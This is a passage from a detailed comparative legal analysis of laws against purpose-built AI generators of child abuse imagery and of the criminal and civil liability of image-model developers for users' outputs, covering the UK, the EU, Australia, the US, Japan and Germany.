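The published descriptions differ on how closely a system must be tied to abuse images. The European Parliament's 2025 negotiating position refers to systems "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes. CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, a summary of the Commission's statement on the final deal, refers to systems "specifically designed or adapted" for the purpose. The IWF refers to systems "built specifically" for it.

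The difference between "primarily" and "specifically" could decide a case in which a company deliberately built an abuse feature into a system that people mostly use for lawful pictures. A court might find that the company had specifically adapted the system for abuse, even though the system as a whole was not designed primarily for it. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, was still waiting for the final text on the day of the deal.

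The negotiators did not intend to criminalise ordinary developers. Lenaers (2026), in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, writes that the provision was hard to negotiate, that it "targets intent and design", and that it does not criminalise general-purpose or open AI technologies. On this account, publishing an open-weight model is lawful even if someone later adapts it to generate abuse images, and only the person who adapts it is liable. Lenaers also says that the legal position of people who designed abuse-image generators had been unclear in some member states.

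The offence may be hard to reconcile with the 2011 directive's option to exempt private use. If the recast keeps that option, a country could allow someone to make a realistic image of an invented child at home but would have to punish them for having software designed to make such images. The exemption would then cover only images made with general-purpose models.

### The Australian bill

In July 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's House of Representatives, introduced the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025). It contains two offences, each with a maximum of 15 years in prison.

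The first is to use the internet or a telephone network to download, access or supply a technology whose "sole or dominant purpose" is to create child abuse material. Offering such a technology or enabling someone else to access it also counts. Unlike the British list, this one includes access, so a person who merely opened such a generator online would commit an offence even if he produced no images. It omits making and possessing, which the British list includes, so a person could build a generator at home without committing this offence, as long as he did not download, access or supply it online. The federal parliament often ties criminal offences to telecommunications because it has clear constitutional power over telecommunications, whereas general criminal law belongs mainly to the states.

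The second offence partly fills that gap. It covers anyone who collects, scrapes or distributes data online intending to train or create such a technology. The data need not be illegal. Ordinary pictures of clothed children would be enough if gathered for this purpose, even if nobody went on to train a model. The prosecutor would therefore depend heavily on evidence of intention, such as messages or notes. A researcher who collected the same pictures for a general-purpose model would commit no offence.

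On the mental element, the bill is more favourable to the accused than the British offence, under which people who possess or supply a generator must prove that they did not know what it was. When an Australian federal offence does not specify what a person must know about a circumstance, the Criminal Code requires the prosecutor to prove recklessness. The prosecutor would therefore have to show that the accused was aware of a substantial risk that the technology's dominant purpose was to create abuse material, and unjustifiably took that risk.

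Chaney's explanatory memorandum to the Australian bill refers to a new offence of "generating child sexual abuse material using a carriage service", but neither offence in the bill punishes generating an image. This omission makes little practical difference because existing law already covers producing abuse material for use online.

The bill's outcome is unclear. Private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without government support, and the House can drop them from its agenda without a vote.

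Australia's closest existing federal offence is section 474.23A of the Criminal Code. It carries up to 20 years in prison for creating, altering, maintaining or promoting an electronic service with the intention that someone use it to commit an abuse-material offence. This could apply to a website that generates abuse images, but it fits a downloadable model file less well because a file is not obviously a service.

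Victoria and Queensland punish people who administer websites used to deal with abuse material, but both states wrote those offences with image-sharing sites in mind. It is unclear whether any Australian state has since created an offence aimed specifically at AI generators. In September 2025, the federal government announced a plan to restrict "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, by placing duties on technology platforms. Restricting these apps does not address AI models that generate images of invented children.

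### The United States and Japan

US federal law appears to have no offence aimed at purpose-built generators. A prosecutor might try to treat the model file itself as an image, because section 1466A, the 2003 offence used against Anderegg, covers stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". But Congress wrote that phrase with ordinary picture files in mind, which always produce the same picture, while a model's output depends on the request. If the phrase covered models in general, almost every general-purpose image model would arguably contain obscene images. The prosecutor's argument is stronger if a model can reproduce a particular training picture almost exactly.

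In 2025 Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software "specifically designed" to create AI-generated CSAM. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or certain deepfakes. The Texas rule is civil, so the state's attorney general can seek financial penalties but not prison sentences. It refers to the state's child pornography statute rather than the newer offence on obscene images of children who may not exist, so a generator that depicted only invented children might fall outside it.

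These laws are open to constitutional challenge where they cover fictional images. A state would struggle to justify punishing someone for a tool that produces only images the First Amendment protects. It could more easily justify punishing the maker of a generator of obscene images, particularly if the maker sells it. Prosecuting someone who builds one at home and keeps it there would raise the question that *Anderegg* left open about making images in private.

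Japan also appears to have no offence aimed at generators. Its child pornography law covers media that visibly depict a real child, and a model file depicts nobody until someone uses it. Article 175, the obscenity provision, covers electronic files. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction under that article of the artist Megumi Igarashi, known as Rokudenashiko, for distributing three-dimensional scan data of her own genitals, even though the data needed further processing before anyone could see an object. But her data described one particular shape, and a model does not contain any particular obscene picture in that way, so treating a model as an obscene file would require a large extension of the case.

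| Law or proposal | Prohibited acts | Required connection with abuse images | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 46A | Make, adapt, possess, supply, offer | Made or adapted "for use for creating" them | 5 years |
| EU recast directive, as reported | Design, adapt, acquire, possess, distribute | Probably "primarily" or "specifically" designed or adapted | At least 2 years, probably |
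| Australian bill | Download, access, supply, offer, enable access; collect data | "Sole or dominant purpose" | 15 years |
| Tennessee | Possess, distribute, produce | "Specifically designed" | Prison (felony) |
| Texas | Develop, distribute | "Sole intent" | Civil penalty |

### Three models under the new wording

Every law in the table should apply to anyone who supplies an AI add-on that was trained on abuse images and advertised to other offenders. The Texas law may be an exception if the add-on generates images only of invented children. In Britain, making the add-on or knowingly keeping a copy is also an offence.

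The main difficulty is proving the add-on's purpose, because nobody can tell it from the numbers in the file. Investigators would have to rely on the training pictures, the name, the advertisement or sample outputs. A parent might use family photographs to train an add-on for putting a daughter on birthday cards, and an offender might use the same photographs to train an almost identical one for producing abuse images. Only the offender's add-on was made to generate abuse images, so he would apparently not commit the British offence by possessing the parent's file instead.

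A harder case is a model adapted to produce pornography of fictional adults, with few restrictions on requests. It can also produce images of children, and its maker knows that some users ask for them. If the maker wanted only adult images, the model was not made for creating abuse images, even if the maker was indifferent to misuse. But if the maker also wanted to attract users looking for images of children, creating those images was one of the model's purposes. Under the Australian bill, the maker could still argue that adult pornography was the dominant purpose. Section 46A contains no word like "dominant" or "primarily", so a secondary purpose might be enough for a conviction in Britain.

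The British impression rule also puts at risk a maker whose characters are supposed to be adults but look much younger. Someone who deliberately adapts a model to produce that appearance is trying to make images that the law treats as images of children, even if every character has a stated age of 18. Misunderstanding the law would be no defence.

The last case is a general-purpose model whose developer knows from testing that it can sometimes produce abuse images. The developer built it to create many kinds of pictures and does not want it to produce abuse images, so none of the laws in the table should apply.

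An English court is unlikely to hold that an image model was made "for use" in producing unlawful images under section 46A merely because its developer knew that some users would produce them. A kitchen knife is not made for use in stabbings, even though its manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people. The contrary argument relies on *R v Woollin* (1998), which allows a jury in a murder case to find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew this. A developer with millions of users may be virtually certain that one of them will produce an unlawful image. If "for use" required only this kind of intention, the offence could cover almost any powerful image model.

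A developer is also not liable under section 46A merely because the training data happened to include abuse images, as LAION-5B did. These images may make a model better at producing others like them, but their presence does not show that the developer wanted that. A developer who found the images and kept them to improve that ability would have wanted it, and so could be liable.

### The government's assurance to developers

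The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" when offenders misuse their models, because it targets offenders who optimise models "specifically to enhance their ability" to create abuse material.

This is probably how the offence will work for general-purpose developers, but section 46A does not exempt them or use the word "specifically". The factsheet's summary of the offence also lists only adapting, possessing, supplying and offering to supply a generator. The Act covers making one too, so it plainly applies to a developer who builds a model from scratch for this purpose. Courts will interpret the words Parliament enacted and are unlikely to give much weight to a factsheet the government published afterwards.

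Parliament could have given makers of permissive adult models more certainty by adding "primarily", as MEPs proposed for the EU directive. That would also have made it easier to sell an abuse generator under cover of a larger lawful product, and prosecutors would have had to show which use mattered more to the maker. The British wording is better suited to catching disguised generators, but it leaves more to the judgement of prosecutors and juries.

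Prosecutors must consider whether a case is in the public interest, and they would have little reason to charge a developer that made a serious effort to prevent misuse. But section 46A does not require the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to a prosecution, whereas the 1978 Act does for cases over indecent images. A private individual or campaign group could therefore try to start a case against a developer, although the Director could take it over and stop it.

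## Criminal liability of a general-purpose developer for what a user makes

The offences on purpose-built generators should not apply to a company that built its model for ordinary pictures. To charge such a company over a user's unlawful image, a prosecutor has to rely on more general law and argue either that the company made or distributed the image itself or that it helped the user. In both cases, the hardest thing to prove is usually what the company knew or wanted.

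### Does the developer make the image?

If a company runs a model on its own servers, its computers create the image and send it to the user. If a developer instead publishes the model's weights, the user's computer creates the image, perhaps years after the release, and the developer never has a copy. Charges of making, possessing or distributing the image therefore do not fit an open-weight developer, however much it knew about misuse.

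They fit a hosted service better, at least physically. In the English case of *Smith and Jayson*, according to the summary in Casemine's *REGINA v. Smith*, Jayson viewed images online and his computer automatically saved copies. The judges held that he had made the images because he had knowingly called them up. A person can therefore be convicted even when the process is automated, if they know what the machine is producing.

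The developer of an image service normally does not know that a particular picture is unlawful, so it lacks the knowledge that the offence requires. It may be certain that a few of its next million pictures will be unlawful, but the chance that any particular one is unlawful remains tiny. The better view is that the user makes the image with the company's server, much as a customer makes a copy with a shop's photocopier.

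US federal law also requires a person to act knowingly, but in Australia someone who sends child abuse material over the internet can be guilty if they were only reckless about what it was. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, so a low rate of misuse should still protect a developer, though less so if the company knows its filters let obvious requests through.

If a moderator recognises that an image in a customer's online gallery is unlawful and leaves it there, the company may then knowingly possess it, although rules that protect hosts could still apply.

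### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so each legal system needs a rule for attributing a person's state of mind to it.

The American rule is the broadest. Since 1909, federal courts have convicted companies of crimes that employees, even quite junior ones, commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts also add together what different employees knew, although that does not easily prove intent.

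Britain's traditional rule was much narrower. Prosecutors had to show that the guilty person was the company's "directing mind and will", according to *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, the main prosecuting body in England and Wales. In a large company, the person who decides how strict an image filter should be would rarely qualify. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes prosecution easier by making a company guilty of any offence a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. At a company whose main product is an image generator, the head of that product would probably count.

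Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. But for the company to be liable under section 250, the manager must have committed an offence, so any defence that acquits the manager also protects the company.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, the test is whether the company expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can prove this from the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or from a corporate culture that tolerated offending. Records showing that managers routinely ignored safety reports would be useful evidence. The company has a defence to a case based on a senior manager's conduct if it took proper care to prevent that conduct.

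The EU's 2011 directive requires member states to make companies liable when someone in a leading position commits one of the directive's offences for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision allows a subordinate to do so. The penalty need not be criminal. France prosecutes companies, while Germany prosecutes only individuals and can impose administrative fines on companies. In Japan, a company can be criminally liable only where a statute provides for it. The child pornography law does so for most of its offences, but the Penal Code does not, so prosecutors can charge only individuals under Article 175.

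### Helping the user

To convict a developer as an accomplice, a prosecutor normally has to prove that the user committed an offence, that the developer's conduct helped, and that the developer had the required state of mind. The developer's contribution is easy to show because the user made the image with its model, so the dispute is nearly always about the developer's state of mind.

In the United States, an accomplice must do something that furthers the crime and intend to make it easier (*Rosemond v. United States*, 2014). In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open the case of a gun dealer who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how he will use the weapon. The Court has since taken a narrow view of suppliers' liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their platforms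 and failing to remove it. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The justices unanimously held that this was not enough, because an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. The last two cases were civil suits, but the Court based its reasoning on criminal law.

Despite these rulings, a supplier who claims to be indifferent can still be convicted. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor enormous quantities of morphine despite an official warning. The scale of the sales and the company's efforts to encourage them showed that it had joined in his crime. An image service that offered discounts to a customer it knew was buying mainly unlawful pictures would be in a similar position.

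British law on accomplices also requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime. The Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing the crime is evidence of that intention but does not amount to it. Prosecutors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have further options under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which created three offences that apply even if the user never goes through with the crime:

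- Section 44 covers a person who intends to encourage or assist an offence. Foreseeing that an act will help is not enough.
- Section 45 covers a person who believes that an offence will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 covers a person who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which.

Sections 45 and 46 require belief rather than desire, so a developer who regrets misuse could still fall within the wording. It is unclear whether statistical near-certainty that some unknown user will offend counts as belief. The typical defendant knows more about their customers than a general-purpose developer does. In *R v Sadique* (2013), for example, the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man whose business supplied chemicals used to dilute illegal drugs. But the Act does not expressly require the helper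 to know who the offender will be.

A developer's main protection is section 50, which gives a defence to people who prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of or reasonably believed to exist. The court considers the seriousness of the anticipated offence and the defendant's claimed purpose. A developer with a useful product and serious safeguards should succeed, but one that switched off a working filter to save money would find the defence harder to prove.

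Moving abroad might not protect a developer, because the Act applies to anyone, anywhere, who knows or believes that the user might act in England or Wales. Section 250 exempts a company from liability for a manager's conduct entirely overseas, but only if the company would not have been guilty if the conduct had been its own. An American developer with British customers therefore probably gains little from this exemption. The 2007 Act restricts prosecutions of online service providers established in the European Economic Area to those that are necessary and proportionate on public policy grounds.

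The maximum sentence is the same as for the offence the developer helped with, which is ten years in prison for making a pseudo-photograph. Prosecuting the developer also requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, as prosecutions under the 1978 Act do.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a developer is liable for aiding a user's offence only if the user committed the offence and the developer intended to aid an offence of that type. A person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Read literally, this definition might include a developer that knows some misuse is inevitable. Courts would probably want evidence that the developer knew more, because Australian law has traditionally required accomplices to know the essential facts of the crime they were helping with.

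### Japan's ruling on Winny

Japan's Supreme Court has decided a case about a developer whose general-purpose software other people used for crime. Isamu Kaneko released the file-sharing program Winny in 2002 and kept publishing new versions for free. In September 2003, one user made 25 video games available through it without permission, and another did the same with two films. Prosecutors charged Kaneko with helping the two users infringe copyright.

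Three courts heard the Winny case, and each applied a different test. The Kyoto District Court convicted the software's developer and fined him ¥1.5 million because he knew how people were using Winny and accepted it. *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case* (Shimada, 2012) reports that the court believed more than 90% of the files shared with such software were under copyright. The Osaka High Court put infringing use of Winny at about 40% and acquitted him. It held that the provider of neutral software is an accomplice only if he recommends using it solely or mainly for crime.

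In December 2011, the final ruling, the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), rejected the High Court's test but upheld the acquittal. The judges wanted to avoid discouraging software development, so they held that a general possibility of misuse was not enough, even if the developer knew of it and accepted it. A provider is an accomplice only in one of these situations:

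- He knows of and accepts a specific and immediate risk of an offence, and someone then commits it.
- It is highly probable that offenders will be too numerous to dismiss as exceptions, he knows and accepts this, and one of them commits the offence.

The judges found that copyright infringement among Winny's users was too widespread to be called exceptional. They acquitted Kaneko because the evidence did not show that he knew this. He had no reliable statistics, his main interest was technical, and he had repeatedly told users not to exchange illegal files.

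If courts applied this test to image models, most general-purpose developers would avoid criminal liability, because unlawful images are presumably a very small share of what their models produce. *Winny* might offer less protection than it appears to if a developer's share were much higher. Kaneko could not see how people used his program, whereas a company that hosts its own model keeps logs and can estimate the rate of misuse.

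Justice Otani dissented on what Kaneko knew. In his view, the warnings to users suggested that Kaneko had recognised the risk of infringement, and Kaneko had continued to supply the program without taking any measures to prevent it.

### A German study of AI providers

The most detailed study of how these principles apply to AI is *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, January 2026), which takes a view close to Otani's. It considers how German criminal law would treat a series of hypothetical cases. Two computer scientists developed the cases. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed them separately, then met to resolve their differences.

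In the basic scenario, someone in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately makes a realistic abuse image. The provider used state-of-the-art safeguards when training the model, has no further control over it, and did not mention abuse images in its terms of use. The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model might be guilty of aiding the offence, but only if they acted intentionally. Under German law, intent includes foreseeing a possible offence and accepting it, but not mere carelessness. Because Germany does not convict companies, the accused would be an individual, such as a researcher or the company's legal representative.

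The study then changed features of the scenario to see how they would affect the provider:

| Feature | Effect on the provider's criminal risk |
|---|---|
| Safeguards are missing or out of date | Higher, because this may show that the provider accepted the risk |
| The terms of use forbid abuse images | No protection, and the ban may show that the provider foresaw them |
| The model's stated purposes include nudity | Higher if other circumstances suggest misuse |
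| Another party modified the model | Liability mainly shifts to whoever modified it last |
| The model makes only artistic images | Some risk remains, because users may publish them |
| The provider hosts the model | The provider may learn of misuse, but can also act against it |
| The provider stores, shares or sells the images | Further offences are possible if it knows what they show |
| The servers are outside Germany | No reliable protection |

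Good safeguards made the most difference, because a conviction for aiding is unlikely if they reduce the risk of abuse images to a level that criminal law tolerates. The study recommends that providers check the training data, test the model for weaknesses, monitor its use and update its filters, and that they consider withdrawing the model if nothing works.

Those safeguards must be state of the art when the user gains access. This happens at every request for a hosted model but at the time of download for a downloadable one, so a provider whose safeguards were excellent in 2024 could be at risk if someone downloads the same file in 2026. Researchers who deposit models in permanent archives may be unable to update or remove them. The study therefore favors hosted models over downloadable ones.

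The study's reasoning leaves providers with little protection apart from their safeguards. It suggests that technical expertise can count against a provider, because an expert cannot easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. It also treats a ban in the terms of use as possible evidence of intent, whereas the majority in *Winny* treated similar warnings as evidence of innocence. Almost every company includes such a ban, so the ban reveals little about intent. Whether the company enforces it seems a better guide. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has at least sued a user, a South Carolina man, for allegedly generating CSAM, while other lawsuits blame the company for what Grok makes (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*).

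The study may also overstate how likely a general-purpose developer is to be criminally liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held since about 2000 that someone doing ordinary professional work is not normally an accomplice merely for thinking that a customer might commit a crime, unless the risk is so high that the professional is in effect supporting someone evidently inclined to offend. A developer does not know of any such inclination in most of its users.

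Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might disagree, and they knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. The closest precedent they cite is from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an internet provider, a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

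France has gone further with Grok. Police searched the Paris office of Elon Musk's platform X in February 2026, in an investigation that includes sexualised deepfakes of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk Amid AI Chatbot* (2026). In May, the Paris prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, a stage before any trial, Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The deepfake allegations concern identifiable people, so the case might not settle how French law treats developers when an image depicts no real person.

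### When the user's act is lawful

A developer cannot be an accomplice to lawful conduct, so it is not liable as one when a user in Japan privately makes and keeps a fully synthetic image. The same applies in any EU country that has used the 2011 directive's option to exempt private use, if the user meets the exemption's conditions. Under Britain's 2007 Act, a developer can be liable even if the user never commits the offence, but only if the conduct the developer expects from the user would be a crime.

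In the United States, if *Anderegg* is right, nobody can be guilty of helping someone possess an obscene synthetic image at home, but a prosecutor could instead charge the developer with aiding its production.

When an innocent request produces an unlawful image, the user has usually committed no crime that the developer could have assisted, even if poor safeguards caused the result.

None of this protects a hosted service from liability for its own acts. The US Supreme Court has refused to give businesses that supply obscene material the protection that people have when they keep it at home. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a website operator "distributes" an obscene file when its server automatically sends the file to a customer who requests it. People who run a public image service might therefore break Article 175 even though their customers do nothing illegal, provided the prosecutor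 could prove that they knew what the service was sending. A developer that publishes weights avoids this risk because it sends users a model rather than an image. For fully synthetic images in Japan, hosting a model is therefore legally riskier than releasing it, the reverse of what the German study recommends.

### A developer that ignores repeated warnings

Suppose a company hosts a general-purpose image model whose filters were good at launch. A child-protection charity reports that the filters no longer stop obvious requests for abuse images. It sends two more reports, and the last lists accounts that are publicly posting obscene, photorealistic images of invented children. The head of the product reads all three, decides that stricter filters would annoy paying customers, and changes nothing. The listed users then make and post more images.

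These warnings cannot make the company guilty of helping with images that users made before it received them. Even for later images, the general reports have a limited effect, because any developer knows that some misuse will occur. They do, however, show that the filters have become inadequate. The list matters more because it gives the company reason to believe that particular customers will offend again.

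The company is probably most at risk in Britain. If the head of the product believed that the listed users would make more images with the service, section 45 seems to apply. The defence of acting reasonably would be difficult, since closing those accounts would have placed little burden on the company and harmed no lawful user. The company would also be guilty under section 250 if the head was a senior manager. The service continues to answer the users' requests, which weakens any argument that merely leaving it running is not an act of assistance. The 2007 Act also treats failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a legal duty as a possible form of assistance.

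An American prosecutor would have a harder case. The company's failure to act resembles the conduct the Supreme Court found insufficient in 2023 and 2025, although the list of accounts makes this case much more specific. The prosecutor would look for evidence that the company wanted the business these users brought. The prosecutor could also charge the company with knowingly distributing the images. If staff strongly suspected what the accounts contained and deliberately avoided checking, a court could treat that as knowledge.

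In Australia, the ignored reports would help to prove that the company knew its service would aid further offences and that its culture tolerated them. Under the German study's approach, they would suggest that whoever was legally responsible had accepted the risk. In Japan, the list could establish the specific and immediate risk that was missing in *Winny*. Making obscene images is lawful there, so the relevant crime would be posting them publicly. Prosecutors could charge only individuals.

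If the company had instead published the model's weights, it could do nothing about copies people already had. Any criminal liability would come from what it did after the warnings, such as continuing to offer the download or releasing a new version with the same weakness. The charge against Kaneko likewise concerned the versions of Winny he released once he knew people were using it to infringe copyright.

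## Civil claims when no real person is depicted

When an image depicts no real person, usually no one has a civil claim, because civil courts mainly compensate people for harm they have suffered. Where there is a claimant, a lawsuit for damages can put pressure on a company that prosecutors have not charged. The claimant in a negligence or product-liability case need not prove that the company wanted anyone to make an unlawful image, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial.

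### The missing claimant

In US federal courts, claimants must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Disgust at a picture or concern for children in general is not enough. State courts and other countries have their own rules on who may sue, but a claim for defamation, invasion of privacy or personal injury always requires a person who suffered that harm.

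*Doe v. Boland* (2012) shows how a civil claim can depend on whether the person depicted is real. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and expert witness for people accused of child pornography offences, edited stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to show courts how hard it is to tell real pictures from altered ones. A federal appeals court upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl, although nobody had abused either of them. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) cites the case as part of the majority view that altered images harm the child they depict. Boland could have made the same point in court with pictures of two invented girls, and there would have been no depicted child to sue him.

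The girls' $150,000 awards came from section 2255 of Title 18, known as Masha's Law. It lets people who were victims of certain federal sexual offences as children claim either their actual losses or that fixed sum. The qualifying offences include the child pornography offences but not section 1466A, the obscenity offence that prosecutors use for fictional images.

### People outside the picture who might sue

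If a developer copied a survivor's abuse images for training, she has a complaint about the copying itself, whatever the model later produces. Masha's Law provides a fixed sum, so she would not have to prove how much this use added to the harm from years of earlier circulation. But the underlying offences require knowledge, and a developer that collected billions of files automatically can say it did not know what they contained. That argument is weaker for a company that kept using LAION-5B after Thiel reported in 2023 that the dataset included abuse images. The survivor must also show that her images were in the training data, which may require a court order to compare the files with lists of known abuse material.

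A survivor whose images were used to train the model would find it harder to claim over the model's output. Pfefferkorn argues that producing images with a model trained on abuse material "arguably does create victims", because it relies on records whose continued circulation harms the children in them. She makes this argument to explain why the state may ban such images. If it were also a basis for damages, a developer could be liable to everyone in the dataset for every picture the model produced. A court would probably want evidence connecting a particular survivor's images to a particular output. The best evidence would be that she is recognisable in the output, but then the image would depict a real person.

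One survivor has made both kinds of claim. In a proposed class action filed in California on 26 August 2026, she accuses xAI of using decades-old images of her abuse to generate new material through Grok, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She says the new images depict her (Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). She also alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Only the allegations about training could succeed without a recognisable person in the output, and they seem the hardest to prove.

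In the EU and the UK, a survivor might have a stronger claim under data protection law, which entitles people to compensation, including for distress, when their personal data is used unlawfully. She would not have to prove a criminal offence.

A child groomed with a synthetic image has also suffered a real injury, even though the child in the picture is invented. Suing the offender is legally straightforward, though he may have no money. In the United States, Masha's Law covers enticing a minor into unlawful sexual activity, but not the separate offence of sending a minor obscene material. A claim against the model's developer is much weaker, because the child would have to show that better safeguards would probably have prevented the harm, even though the offender could have used a different model or ordinary pornography.

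State attorneys general do not need an injury of their own to sue under consumer protection statutes when a company misleads the public, and they can seek penalties and court orders. If a company says its image generator blocks sexual images of children when it does not, the statement is false whether the children are real or invented. This is the most promising civil claim over fully synthetic images, but the company is penalized for what it said about the product. A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue, although some consumer laws also prohibit unfair practices or hiding important facts.

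### Section 230 and a company's own model

Defendants may raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 against any US claim over a model's output. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone posts a defamatory message on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Meta. The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one item can have several providers.

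The argument against protecting AI companies under Section 230 is that the image came from the company's own model rather than a third party, since the user only typed a sentence. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, believes it is no defence for content that ChatGPT creates (Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*). AI companies can reply that a model recombines what other people wrote or photographed, and that a user who asked for something unlawful is responsible for what makes the image unlawful. The second reply is stronger because courts often ask who contributed to the illegality, but it works poorly if the user's request was innocent.

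The most relevant recent ruling is about investment fraud. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that although the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers, the wording was "still the creation of Meta" (*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). On the same day, he dismissed a related case brought by people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements, because they complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements.

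*Bouck* is a weak precedent. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and in June the judge dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims. Still, his reasoning applies even more naturally to an image generator, which supplies the entire picture.

In other cases, courts have avoided the Section 230 issue. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false story that ChatGPT had invented about him, the company won under ordinary defamation law without relying on Section 230 (Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue Google over its chatbot's false accusations, also applying ordinary defamation rules at this stage (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Both men could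 sue because the chatbots had named them.

Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies, but a bill to deny them this protection failed in the Senate after Ted Cruz objected, according to Fortune (2025). The protection became less useful to companies in August 2026, when the federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* criticises the ruling, arguing that the law's main benefit was ending weak cases early.

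Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, and its exception for them names the federal chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. A federal prosecutor could therefore charge a company under section 1466A even if Section 230 covered the image. Courts have generally held that this exception does not extend to private lawsuits based on criminal statutes, so a claimant using Masha's Law still has to overcome the Section 230 defence. State prosecutors also have to overcome it. The defence should not block a claim that a company copied abuse images for training, because such a claim does not treat the company as a publisher. It should not protect a company's own false statements about safety either.

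Section 230 may not protect developers that publish a model's weights, because it covers providers and users of an "interactive computer service", which normally involves access to a server, and a downloaded model does not need one. But these developers do not make the image themselves, so a claimant would probably have to argue that the model itself was defective.

### Product liability in the EU and elsewhere

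The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes that argument easier. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI software that runs on the company's servers. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless.

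A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse. A company's liability is not reduced merely because another person, such as an offender using its model, helped to cause the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

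These rules help claimants only if they have suffered a type of damage the directive recognises:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Someone who becomes mentally ill after an offender grooms them with a synthetic image could in principle claim against the developer. So could a user who becomes ill after an innocent request produces an abusive picture, though proving the cause would be difficult. Neither an invasion of privacy nor offence to public morals is enough by itself to support a claim.

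The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an open-weight model is therefore probably exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid service is not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people suing over AI under national fault-based rules, but withdrew it in 2025.

Product liability statutes in the UK and Japan were written for physical goods and probably do not cover software supplied on its own. Australia's consumer law counts software as goods. In the United States, state law governs the question, and courts disagree. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot. None of these systems compensates anyone merely because an image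 exists.

### The lawsuits over Grok

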